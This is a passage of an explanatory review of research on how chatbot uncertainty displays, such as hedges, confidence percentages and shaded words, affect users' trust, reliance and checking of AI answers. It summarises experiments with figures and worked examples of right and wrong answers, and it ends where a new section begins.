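A percentage is more exact than a word, but users may not know what it is a percentage of. Warren and colleagues' interviews revealed several interpretations. For example, suppose a chatbot gives an answer about labetalol that contains ten statements, and marks it "80%":

- If the figure is the chance that the whole answer is right, there is a one-in-five chance that it contains a mistake.
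- If it is the share of the answer that is accurate, two of the ten statements are wrong, and the user should look for them.
- If it measures how closely the answer follows its source, the answer could score 100% and still be wrong because the source is wrong.

Someone who needs only the dose would also want to know how likely that one statement is to be right, which may differ greatly from the figure for the whole answer.

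The direction of the scale can also confuse users. A high figure was reassuring in Warren and colleagues' display, which showed confidence, but a warning in Villavicencio and colleagues' display, which showed uncertainty. A user who moved between two such products could easily misread "80%".

Developers could make a confidence score of 80% clearer by describing a set of similar answers, such as "About 80 of every 100 answers with this mark are right". In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, people trusted forecasts given as a number of days out of 100 slightly more than percentages. That result may not apply to chatbots, but the longer wording at least keeps readers from thinking that 80% of this particular answer is accurate.

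Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought a label such as "high confidence" was enough for a simple question with a clear answer, but preferred a percentage when the topic was complicated or the stakes were high. One participant said they would want the figure to be 100% for a question about their own health. A user with that standard might reject an answer worth considering because it was shown with 90% confidence.

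The evidence does not show whether words or numbers are better overall. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with plain labels than with percentages, but the experiment measured ratings and did not ask people to make a decision. A developer could show both, such as "low confidence (30%)". The number would limit disagreement about what the word means, and the word would make clear which end of the scale is good.

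### One score, several scores or shaded words

A single score cannot show which part of a long answer is doubtful, so more detailed displays seem likely to help people check the right parts. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 Americans, nearly all with university degrees.

Participants answered medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model. All four groups saw the same answers, half of them wrong, and could follow links or use a search panel. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for the main claim and for each statement for or against it ("relation-level"), and the fourth saw red shading on uncertain words ("token-level").

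| Measure | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps (relation-level) | Words (token-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Own answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Asterisks again mark significant differences from the group without a display. No display significantly changed how often people were right, how confident they were in the AI's answers, or how they rated the system afterwards.

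Shading individual words raised agreement with the answers by 5.6 points, whereas a warning should lower it. Agreement rose about as much for wrong answers (from 51.7% to 57.3%) as for right ones (82.7% to 88.6%), so the shading did not help people identify mistakes.

One reason may be that the shading measured how predictable each word was. A longer word can consist of several tokens, and Villavicencio and colleagues combined their probabilities. If a word's three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its uncertainty would be:

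1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

But a word can be hard to predict without being wrong. For example, a model might give similar probabilities to "high" and "raised" when either would be correct. It might also give a very high probability to the wrong drug dose. Most words in a fluent sentence are fairly easy to predict, so an answer may have little shading and look reassuring even when its main claim is false. Some participants used the red words as a guide to what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

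The diagram of reasoning steps had a different drawback, in that people who saw it checked less. They clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often (74.3% compared with 67.5%). Yet the diagram reduced people's confidence in their own answers by 0.29 points (0.40 standard deviations), compared with 0.16 points (0.23 standard deviations) for the single score.

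Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking answers elsewhere. One participant saw no need to verify answers because the tool had already summarised the key information. That would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but the model that wrote the answer also produced the scores, and models are often overconfident about their own mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues found, according to UC Irvine, that people had more confidence in longer explanations even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A detailed uncertainty display may likewise look like evidence of careful work.

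Detailed scores can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. Suppose an answer depends on five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Five scores of 90% look much better than one of 59%, although both describe the same answer. A display of separate steps therefore needs a score for the conclusion too. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram had one, so this effect cannot fully explain their result.

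The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the level of detail, because the three displays also differed in their visual design and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail calls for its own methods, but it means that a clearer way of marking words might not raise agreement. The rise in agreement was also barely statistically significant, in a study that measured many outcomes. The fall in checking is more convincing because it appeared in both link clicks and searches. Its size is uncertain, though, because another analysis in the paper gives link-clicking rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones in the same group, which do not fit an overall rate of 31.8%.

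### Uncertainty about the world and about the model

A display can also show whether the system's uncertainty comes from randomness in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). People may excuse randomness more readily, as they seem to with human advisers.

In *More Than Confidence Scores*, a study for the information systems conference AMCIS, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) tested explanations of the two kinds of uncertainty, randomness in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge. Their 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. Explaining either kind made people rely on the AI's predictions significantly less than showing no uncertainty did, but randomness in the data reduced reliance more. Both explanations also made people slightly more satisfied with the system and more likely to find it useful.

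This does not necessarily contradict the idea that people excuse randomness. Asrzad and colleagues measured how much people relied on the predictions, and someone can give little weight to a forecast about something unpredictable while still thinking the forecaster highly competent.

The result is still odd, because randomness is usually a poor reason to prefer one's own judgement. If a patient's costs depend on whether they have an accident next year, neither the AI nor the user can predict them precisely. A gap in the model's knowledge is a better reason to ignore its prediction, since the user may know something about the patient that the model does not, so reliance should have fallen more when the AI lacked knowledge. Perhaps participants took "randomness in the data" to mean that the data was faulty.

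Clinicians seem to distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty more in line with theory. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked them about an AI that prescribes drugs on its own and passes some cases to a human. They read one scenario for each kind of uncertainty, without the technical names. About 60% thought the two scenarios called for fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case, while 23% would have treated them the same way.

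When the uncertainty was aleatoric (for example, the evidence supports two treatments), 71.0% of clinicians wanted the AI to summarise the competing options and 15.3% wanted it to give no recommendation. When the uncertainty was epistemic (for example, the model has seen few similar cases), 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. These were stated preferences, and clinicians might behave differently with a real patient, but they suggest that experts, at least, could use a display that separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

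### The features compared

The table gives the most likely effects of each feature. Unless it says otherwise, the comparison is with an answer that shows no uncertainty.

| Feature | Perceived competence | Reliance | Checking | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | Perhaps slightly lower | Lower: agreement down 6 points | More searches for hedged answers, but no clear rise overall | Moderate for reliance, weak for competence: one experiment, 404 people |
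| Impersonal hedge | No visible change | Lower for hedged answers than unhedged ones; overall fall not significant | More time on hedged answers; rise in searches not significant | Moderate for hedged answers, weak overall: same experiment |
| Stronger hedge instead of a milder one | Not measured separately | Lower | More people choose to look the answer up | Good for the direction, weak for the effect of any exact phrase |
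| Percentage instead of a label | Not measured separately; trust slightly lower | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: a small difference in ratings of one screenshot |
| One score for the whole answer | No clear change in ratings of the system | No clear change | No clear change | Weak: 48 people per group |
| Scores for reasoning steps | No clear change in ratings of the system | Agreement unchanged | Lower: fewer links opened and fewer searches | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size |
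| Shading on individual words | No clear change in ratings of the system | Higher: agreement up 6 points | No clear change | Weak: one borderline result |
| Blaming randomness instead of gaps in knowledge | Unknown | Lower | Unknown | Weak: one experiment, 240 people |

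## Do users reject the wrong answers, or simply accept fewer?

When an uncertainty display makes people accept fewer answers, they may be rejecting wrong answers, right ones or both. The developer wants them to reject the wrong ones. Average acceptance falls in every case, so researchers have to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, with and without the display, to tell which happened.

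### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Without a display, users accept 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The developer then tests a blanket hedge, which opens every answer with "I'm not sure, but", and a low-confidence label, which appears mostly on wrong answers. With the hedge, users accept 60% of each kind, or 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. With the label, they also accept 60 answers, but 54 are right. When users reject an answer, they have a 50% chance of getting the question right on their own.

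| | No display | Blanket hedge | Well-aimed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 (90%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Answers rejected | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected, then answered correctly by the user | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Final total correct | 68 | 62 | 74 |

Both displays cut the number of accepted answers from 90 to 60. But the blanket hedge leaves users with six fewer correct answers than before, while the label leaves them with six more. A researcher who reported only average acceptance would conclude that the two displays had the same effect.

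The difference comes from the 30 extra answers that users reject. With the blanket hedge, 21 of those answers were right. Users get only 15 right on their own, so they lose six. With the label, only nine were right, so users gain six by getting 15 right themselves. A display therefore raises the final total if users do better than the system on the extra answers they reject.

The result also depends on what users can do without the system. If they were right only 30% of the time after rejecting an answer, the total would be 66 with or without the label. If they could look things up and were right 90% of the time, even the blanket hedge would raise the total from 72 to 78, and the label would raise it to 90 with the same number of look-ups.

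The totals treat all mistakes as equally serious, which is often unrealistic. Suppose accepting a right answer earns one point, accepting a wrong one loses five, and rejecting an answer scores nothing. The scores are then −72 with no display, −48 with the blanket hedge and +24 with the label. The blanket hedge now beats no display because a system that is right 70% of the time is not reliable enough to follow when mistakes are this serious. Reducing users' trust can therefore be better than leaving it too high, though the label still does far better than either the hedge or no display.

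Some researchers measure *agreement*, the share of all decisions that match the AI's, including those the user would have made anyway. Others measure *switching*, which counts only cases where the user first disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, as well as separate rates for right and wrong advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers often examine reliance on helpful and unhelpful advice separately. But Raees and Papangelis had to leave several experiments out of their review because the researchers measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

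### How people respond to a confidence figure

*Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence* (Antifakos, Kern and colleagues, 2005) reports an early experiment with 14 students. The students watched five-second videos of everyday situations, such as riding a tram or attending a lecture, and imagined carrying a phone that automatically chose whether to stay silent, vibrate or ring. For each video, they moved a slider between "no" and "yes" to show whether they would check the phone's choice. The phone's confidence was 50%, 70% or 90%. The students rated every situation at each level, once with a bar showing the confidence and once without.

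Students tended to check less when the bar showed 90% and slightly more when it showed 50%. The bar's effect on checking depended significantly on the confidence level, as we would expect if they were using the information. They also checked most in situations where the wrong setting would matter most to them, such as a lecture or a library.

Antifakos and colleagues concluded that displaying confidence increased trust, because people checked less overall. They suggested that people who see no figure assume the phone is more than 50% confident. But the change in average trust depends on how often the phone is confident. If most of the bars had shown 50%, the same reactions could have left average trust unchanged or even lowered it. The different reactions to high and low confidence are therefore a more useful finding than the average increase.

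The evidence is limited. The students only said what they would do, and they didn't have to spend any time or effort checking. The results are also broken down by confidence, not by whether the phone chose correctly, and a large difference in acceptance between confidence levels can mean a much smaller one between right and wrong choices. Suppose the phone makes 100 choices at each of three confidence levels and its figures are accurate, so that 90, 70 and 50 of the choices are right. Without the bar, people accept 60% of choices at every level. With it, they accept 80%, 60% and 40%. They therefore accept 64% of the right choices (134 of 210) and 51% of the wrong ones (46 of 90). The difference is 40 points between high and low confidence but only 13 points between right and wrong choices, because many low-confidence choices were right.

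Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, recruited 72 people online to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000. They made their own prediction first and then chose between it and the AI's. They gained five cents for each correct final prediction and lost two cents for each wrong one.

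Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". People who did not see this switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether it was sure or unsure. Those who did see it switched significantly more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch a little less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when people had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Because the confidence figures were well calibrated, people who saw them relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right.

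People don't always respond to how much uncertainty a display shows. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, had 190 people predict apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with help from a model. Some saw only the model's predicted rent. Others also saw a curve of likely rents, which could be narrow, wide, lopsided or two-peaked. All the curves brought people's predictions closer to the model's, even though a wide curve is a reason to give the model less weight. But people with machine learning experience agreed with the model most when the curve was narrow.

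McGrath and colleagues' display raised reliance even when it showed great uncertainty, which is the opposite of trust erosion. It is hard to know whether the extra reliance was a mistake, because they drew the curves by hand rather than deriving them from the model. The shaded words in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment also raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

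Although people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment trusted the AI more selectively, the confidence figures did not significantly improve their final predictions. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. With or without the figures, people working with the AI did not significantly outperform the AI alone.

The main reason was that the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. Suppose the AI is right on 55% of its hardest cases, and a person can only guess at them. When the two disagree, the AI is still slightly more likely to be right. The person can correctly infer from a low confidence figure that the AI may be wrong, but they have no better answer of their own.

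On the easy cases, people and the AI usually agreed, so switching could gain little. Each person saw 16 cases where the AI was more than 80% confident. If they disagreed with it on four of these, and the display persuaded them to switch on one more, they would gain at most one correct answer out of 40, or 2.5 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size, because chance alone would move one person's score on 40 cases by about seven points and each half of the comparison had only 36 people. The result is good evidence against a large improvement in accuracy, but not against a small one.

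Zhang and colleagues also tried to give half the participants an advantage over the AI by withholding from it the most useful of the eight facts, whether the individual was married. They told participants that the AI lacked this fact and labelled it "extra information for you". This made no significant difference to how much people relied on the AI, perhaps because its accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% in a separate test. Users need knowledge that makes up for the AI's mistakes, and a fact that barely affects its accuracy is not much help.

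The same arithmetic can make indiscriminate trust look like an improvement. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which an AI detected deception 87% of the time and people working alone managed 51%. Showing people the AI's accuracy or explanations made them accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Their decisions still improved because the AI was much more accurate than they were. Final accuracy can't replace separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, because it can rise when people become less critical and stay the same when they become more selective.

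Steyvers and colleagues found that trust that better matched accuracy did not improve decisions about language models' answers either. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations were far too confident in the multiple-choice answers. Another 179 people read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

Steyvers and colleagues linked this wording to the model's confidence, as UC Irvine's summary describes, only after the experiment. During the experiment, each question appeared about equally often with each wording, however confident the model was. The researchers then kept only the ratings where wording and confidence matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In these cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and separated right answers from wrong ones better than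 they did with ordinary explanations.

This simulation may underestimate how much it helps to match a model's wording to its confidence. Much of the wording participants saw did not match, so they had little reason to learn to rely on it. If a chatbot's wording always matched its confidence, users could learn over time that its hedges were informative.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and the matched wording did not improve their choices. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to correct it. Longer explanations did not help them spot errors either. Their estimates scored 0.54 for telling right answers from wrong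 ones when they read long explanations and 0.57 when they read only the answer and its hedge, where 0.5 is chance.

These two experiments tested people with little specialist knowledge who had to rely on what they already knew. But someone who sees a low-confidence label on a dose of labetalol can look it up in a reference book without knowing more about drugs than the chatbot does, as long as they know where to check and have time.

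### When people notice a display but do not act on it

Lack of time can stop people from acting on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches the claims to evidence in scientific papers. It also shows relevant claims that the answer left out. A claim without support is a warning that the chatbot may be wrong, although the interface gives no confidence figure.

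The participants, 26 researchers at NASA, edited two texts that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary links to the sources for the other. They trusted the chatbot less with PaperTrail, rating it 3.68 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.22 with the links, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. But they left about the same amount of the original text unchanged in both cases. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the links, not a significant difference.

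People's questionnaire answers suggested that PaperTrail made them more cautious, but their editing showed no sign of it. With the ordinary links, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. PaperTrail may therefore have weakened the relationship between trust and behaviour.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of selective reliance. A researcher who deletes only one false sentence has relied on the text selectively, but gets almost the same score as someone who corrects a few words without checking anything. One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to verify the text. The experiment therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find the wrong claims, and with 26 people it could have missed a modest change in editing.

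More than half the participants mentioned a lack of time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One participant wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the simple links, and some complained of clutter. A more detailed warning takes longer to read, which leaves less time to act on it.

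People also ignore some displays because they aren't useful. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each human team agreed on an answer and then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence figure and an explanation. The team could keep its answer, adopt one of the agents' answers or think of a new one.

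The teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the agents' answers and 81.7% afterwards. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. When they were wrong and an agent had offered the right answer, they kept their own only 3.9% of the time. The teams relied on the agents very selectively, but the confidence figures seem to have had little to do with it. Confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched, and a researcher who watched recordings of the games found that teams rarely gave it as their reason. When they did go by confidence, they ended up right only a little over half the time.

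The confidence figures were a poor guide partly because different people had built the agents, so one agent's 90% did not mean the same as another's. Once, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent wrongly said carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly said nitrogen with 87%.

The teams had better evidence in their own knowledge and in whether the two agents agreed, and they used both. They were also more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation referred to specific clues in the question. But an agent's agreement with the team could mislead it. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time, although there were only 31 such cases. Gor and colleagues observed these decisions without varying the confidence figures, so they can't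 say what effect better figures would have had.

In another part of the game, agents could answer without asking the humans, and a team could mute an agent it did not trust. Muting is an extreme way of accepting fewer answers, because the team loses the agent's right answers along with its wrong ones. But Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their agents on. An early wrong answer lost the team five points and barred all its members from answering that question, so an unreliable agent could easily hurt a team's score more than it helped.

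### Well-aimed and badly aimed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately for several displays, including two sets of hedges that differed only in where they appeared. In the experiment's puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen.

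In the experiment, 210 people read recorded conversations of this kind. After each of the AI's moves, they said whether they would accept it or step in, for example by undoing the move or asking for an explanation. GPT-4.1, an older model, made the moves, and only about 36% of them were right.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
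| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges that the researchers placed on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the puzzle board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often. The description helped a great deal, although it expressed no doubt, because people could compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for. It accounted for more than half of the 37-point gap in acceptance between right and wrong moves seen with the researchers' hedges.

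The researchers used the answer key to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Compared with the description alone, these hedges reduced acceptance by about 21 points for wrong moves and only five for right moves. The drop for wrong moves was barely statistically significant. No real system could place hedges this way, so the result shows what an ideal display might achieve.

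For the other set of hedges, the researchers used the model's own estimates of which piece the person meant, and added a hedge when the probability was spread widely over several pieces. This marked 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. But about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well.

Compared with the description alone, the model's hedges cut acceptance of right moves by about 18 points and of wrong moves by about seven. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the pattern is worse than trust erosion because acceptance fell more for right moves than for wrong ones. People accepted right moves 49% of the time when a hedge appeared, compared with 87% for the same moves without it. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that the model failed to hedge, perhaps because the lack of a hedge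 reassured them, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

By these rates, people accepted roughly 50% of all moves with the researchers' hedges and 54% with the model's. These averages are close, as in the invented chatbot example, but one set of hedges made people much better at telling right moves from wrong ones, and the other seems to have made them worse. Both sets made the AI sound much less confident, and by similar amounts, so it is unlikely that the results differed because more people noticed one set.

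The participants were judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences. The AI was also wrong so often that someone who rejected every move would have been right nearly two-thirds of the time. With a more reliable system, hedging on right answers would matter more, because there would be more right answers to hedge.

### When a label helps

A low-confidence label leads people to reject some of the system's answers. This increases the number of correct decisions when, on those questions, people would be right more often without the system than the system is. The developer therefore needs a confidence signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and users who see the label need a better option than accepting the answer.

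The uncertainty signal may have to be quite accurate for labels to improve users' final answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes further tests with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, in which a rule that hedged the less certain half of the moves would have marked 57–68% of the wrong ones but also 41–48% of the right ones. Suppose the chatbot from the first example has a similar signal and labels 60% of its 30 wrong answers and 45% of its 70 right ones. If users accept 40% of the labelled answers and 90% of the others, they accept about 68% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which is slightly more selective than before. But the final total falls from 68 correct answers to about 65, because nearly two-thirds of the labelled answers were right and users are right only half the time on their own.

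With a better signal that marks 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, the total rises to between 70 and 71. A developer with a weaker signal may still help users by labelling only the few answers the model is least sure about, if most of those are wrong.

The experiments differ in what users could rely on instead of the AI at least as much as they differ in the signals. The puzzle participants knew which piece they wanted, and the quiz players had years of practice, while most people in the census and multiple-choice experiments had no special knowledge. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. The review covered explanations and other ways of improving reliance as well as uncertainty displays. Seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Novices who couldn't check an answer would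 have struggled to benefit from even a very accurate warning.

People also need to pay attention to the label and have time to act on it. Zhang and colleagues made participants wait ten seconds before submitting each prediction and paid them for being right, which gave them time and a reason to look at the confidence figure. Someone skimming a chatbot's answers at work may have neither. If half the users in the first example ignored the well-aimed label, its benefit would fall from six extra correct answers per 100 to three.

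## What happens to trust as users see right and wrong answers

New users judge an uncertainty display without knowing how well the system performs. As they use the system, they learn that some answers were right and others wrong, and this record, which Fogg calls earned credibility, gradually replaces their first impression.

Each outcome gives the user evidence about the system's accuracy and its confidence figures, and can raise trust in one while lowering trust in the other. Suppose a chatbot gives a baking time, marks it "30% confident", and the cake burns. The chatbot now looks less accurate, but its figures look more believable because the low one was a fair warning. If it had marked the same answer "90% confident", both its accuracy and its figures would look worse. A right answer marked "30% confident" makes the chatbot look more accurate but its figures less useful.

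### How little one mistake proves

If a chatbot's answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time, the chance that the first five a user sees are all right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about 41% of users will see at least one error among them. The table compares this chatbot with an overconfident one, whose answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time.

| What the user sees among answers marked 90% | Chance with the calibrated chatbot | Chance with the overconfident chatbot |
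|---|---|---|
| Exactly one error in five | 33% | 36% |
| Six or more errors in twenty | 1% | 58% |

One error in five is almost equally likely with either chatbot, so the user learns very little from it. Six errors in twenty would be good evidence of overconfidence. But if the chatbot states 90% confidence in a third of its answers, the user has to ask about 60 questions to see twenty of them, then find out and remember whether each one was right. Most people will form an opinion much sooner, so it will depend partly on luck.

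### A few confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game used to study how a short run of misleading confidence figures affects people's trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision, and then learned whether they had won. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers.

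The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. A control group saw only normal answers. Two other groups saw ten normal answers, then five with misleading confidence, then 45 more normal ones. The five misleading answers were wrong with confidence of at least 70% for one group, and right with confidence of 40% or less for the other.

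The confident errors did lasting damage to trust. People who had seen them bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. The unconfident right answers reduced bets less but cost people nearly as much money. People who had seen them later earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for those who had seen the confident errors and 5.2 for the control group.

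Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of a bet as a measure of trust, but people could also bet that an answer was wrong. Someone who thought the AI was incompetent could have bet ten cents against it every time. A small bet therefore suggests that a person is unsure how to read the AI's confidence, rather than convinced that the AI is incompetent.

Another experiment varied the number of confident errors.

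| Confident errors | Earned per question afterwards | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judged correctly, up to question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
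| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error did not significantly reduce people's bets, which is reasonable because one error is weak evidence. After five or more errors, people gradually got better again at judging which answers were right, but their bets hardly recovered. Some of this caution was sensible, because the AI had become unreliable without warning and people couldn't know that it wouldn't happen again.

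The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. When the AI made confident errors only in trivia or only in maths, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Users who see a chatbot being confidently wrong about tax law may therefore trust its cooking advice a little less too, even if that advice is as good as ever.

### Learning to correct a confidence figure

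People can learn to correct for a system's overconfidence if the system is consistent and they see every outcome. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately found out. They did this 50 times and earned a cent for each correct answer. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

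The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its confidence had a different meaning in each.

| Condition | When the AI was usually right | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
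| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of people in that condition were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Those who failed to learn mostly ended up ignoring the confidence figures instead of treating high confidence as a sign of a wrong answer.

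Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

In this model, c is the displayed confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers that estimate at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly the person responds to differences in displayed confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the displayed confidence exactly as given, while someone with w = 0 ignores it.

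At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. With these values, a person judges an answer marked 50% to be about 65% likely to be right, and an answer marked 30% to be about 50% likely. By the end, people who had used the overconfident AI judged an answer marked 50% to be about 13% likely to be right, while those who had used the underconfident AI judged it to be about 92% likely.

In the model, each outcome changes b and w in proportion to how surprising it was. The surprise is 1 − v if the answer was right and −v if it was wrong. With the starting values, an answer marked 90% seems 89% likely to be right, so the surprise is −0.89 for an error and only 0.11 for a right answer. If people learned equally fast from both, about eight right answers would make up for one error. Trust in a well-calibrated system would then fall sharply after each error and recover slowly, but stay roughly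 level over time.

People learned at different speeds from right and wrong answers. When the AI was overconfident, an error changed their baseline trust more than an equally surprising right answer did, but when the AI was underconfident, right answers changed that trust more. Both patterns helped people correct for the AI's over- or underconfidence.

These results look more hopeful than those of the betting game, partly because the AI's bias never changed. People could correct for it once and keep the correction, whereas in the betting game the AI became unreliable and then recovered. The task was also unusually easy to learn. A perfect observer could have used the confidence figures to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time, but real confidence signals are much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if people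 saw outcomes late or never.

### Confidence compared with a known record

When people know how often a system has been right, its stated confidence has much less influence. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. People made their own prediction, saw a model's prediction and confidence, and then made a final choice. The model's confidence was always between 50% and 80% for some people and always above 80% for others.

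The researchers also told people that the model had been right on either 60% or 90% of earlier cases. After 20 predictions, they revealed that it had been right on either 11 or 19 of them, without saying which ones. People then made 20 more predictions. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each kind of information affected people in this second half.

| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
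|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Switching to the model's prediction | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

High confidence made individual predictions seem more likely to be right, but people did not follow the model more often or say they trusted it more. Even in the first half, before people knew the model's record, its confidence had no clear effect on how much they said they trusted it. This suggests that a system can often sound unsure without losing much trust overall. But each person saw either low or high confidence throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether people respond to differences in confidence between answers, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' census experiment.

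People probably gave the model's record too much weight. In the second half, every version of the model made the same predictions and got 16 out of 20 right, yet people trusted it far more if it had done well earlier. A model that gets 19 out of 20 right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy from about 75% to nearly 100%. Rechkemmer and Yin warn against relying so heavily on so few cases, and a chatbot user may know the outcome of far fewer than 20 answers.

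### When feedback makes people trust good answers less

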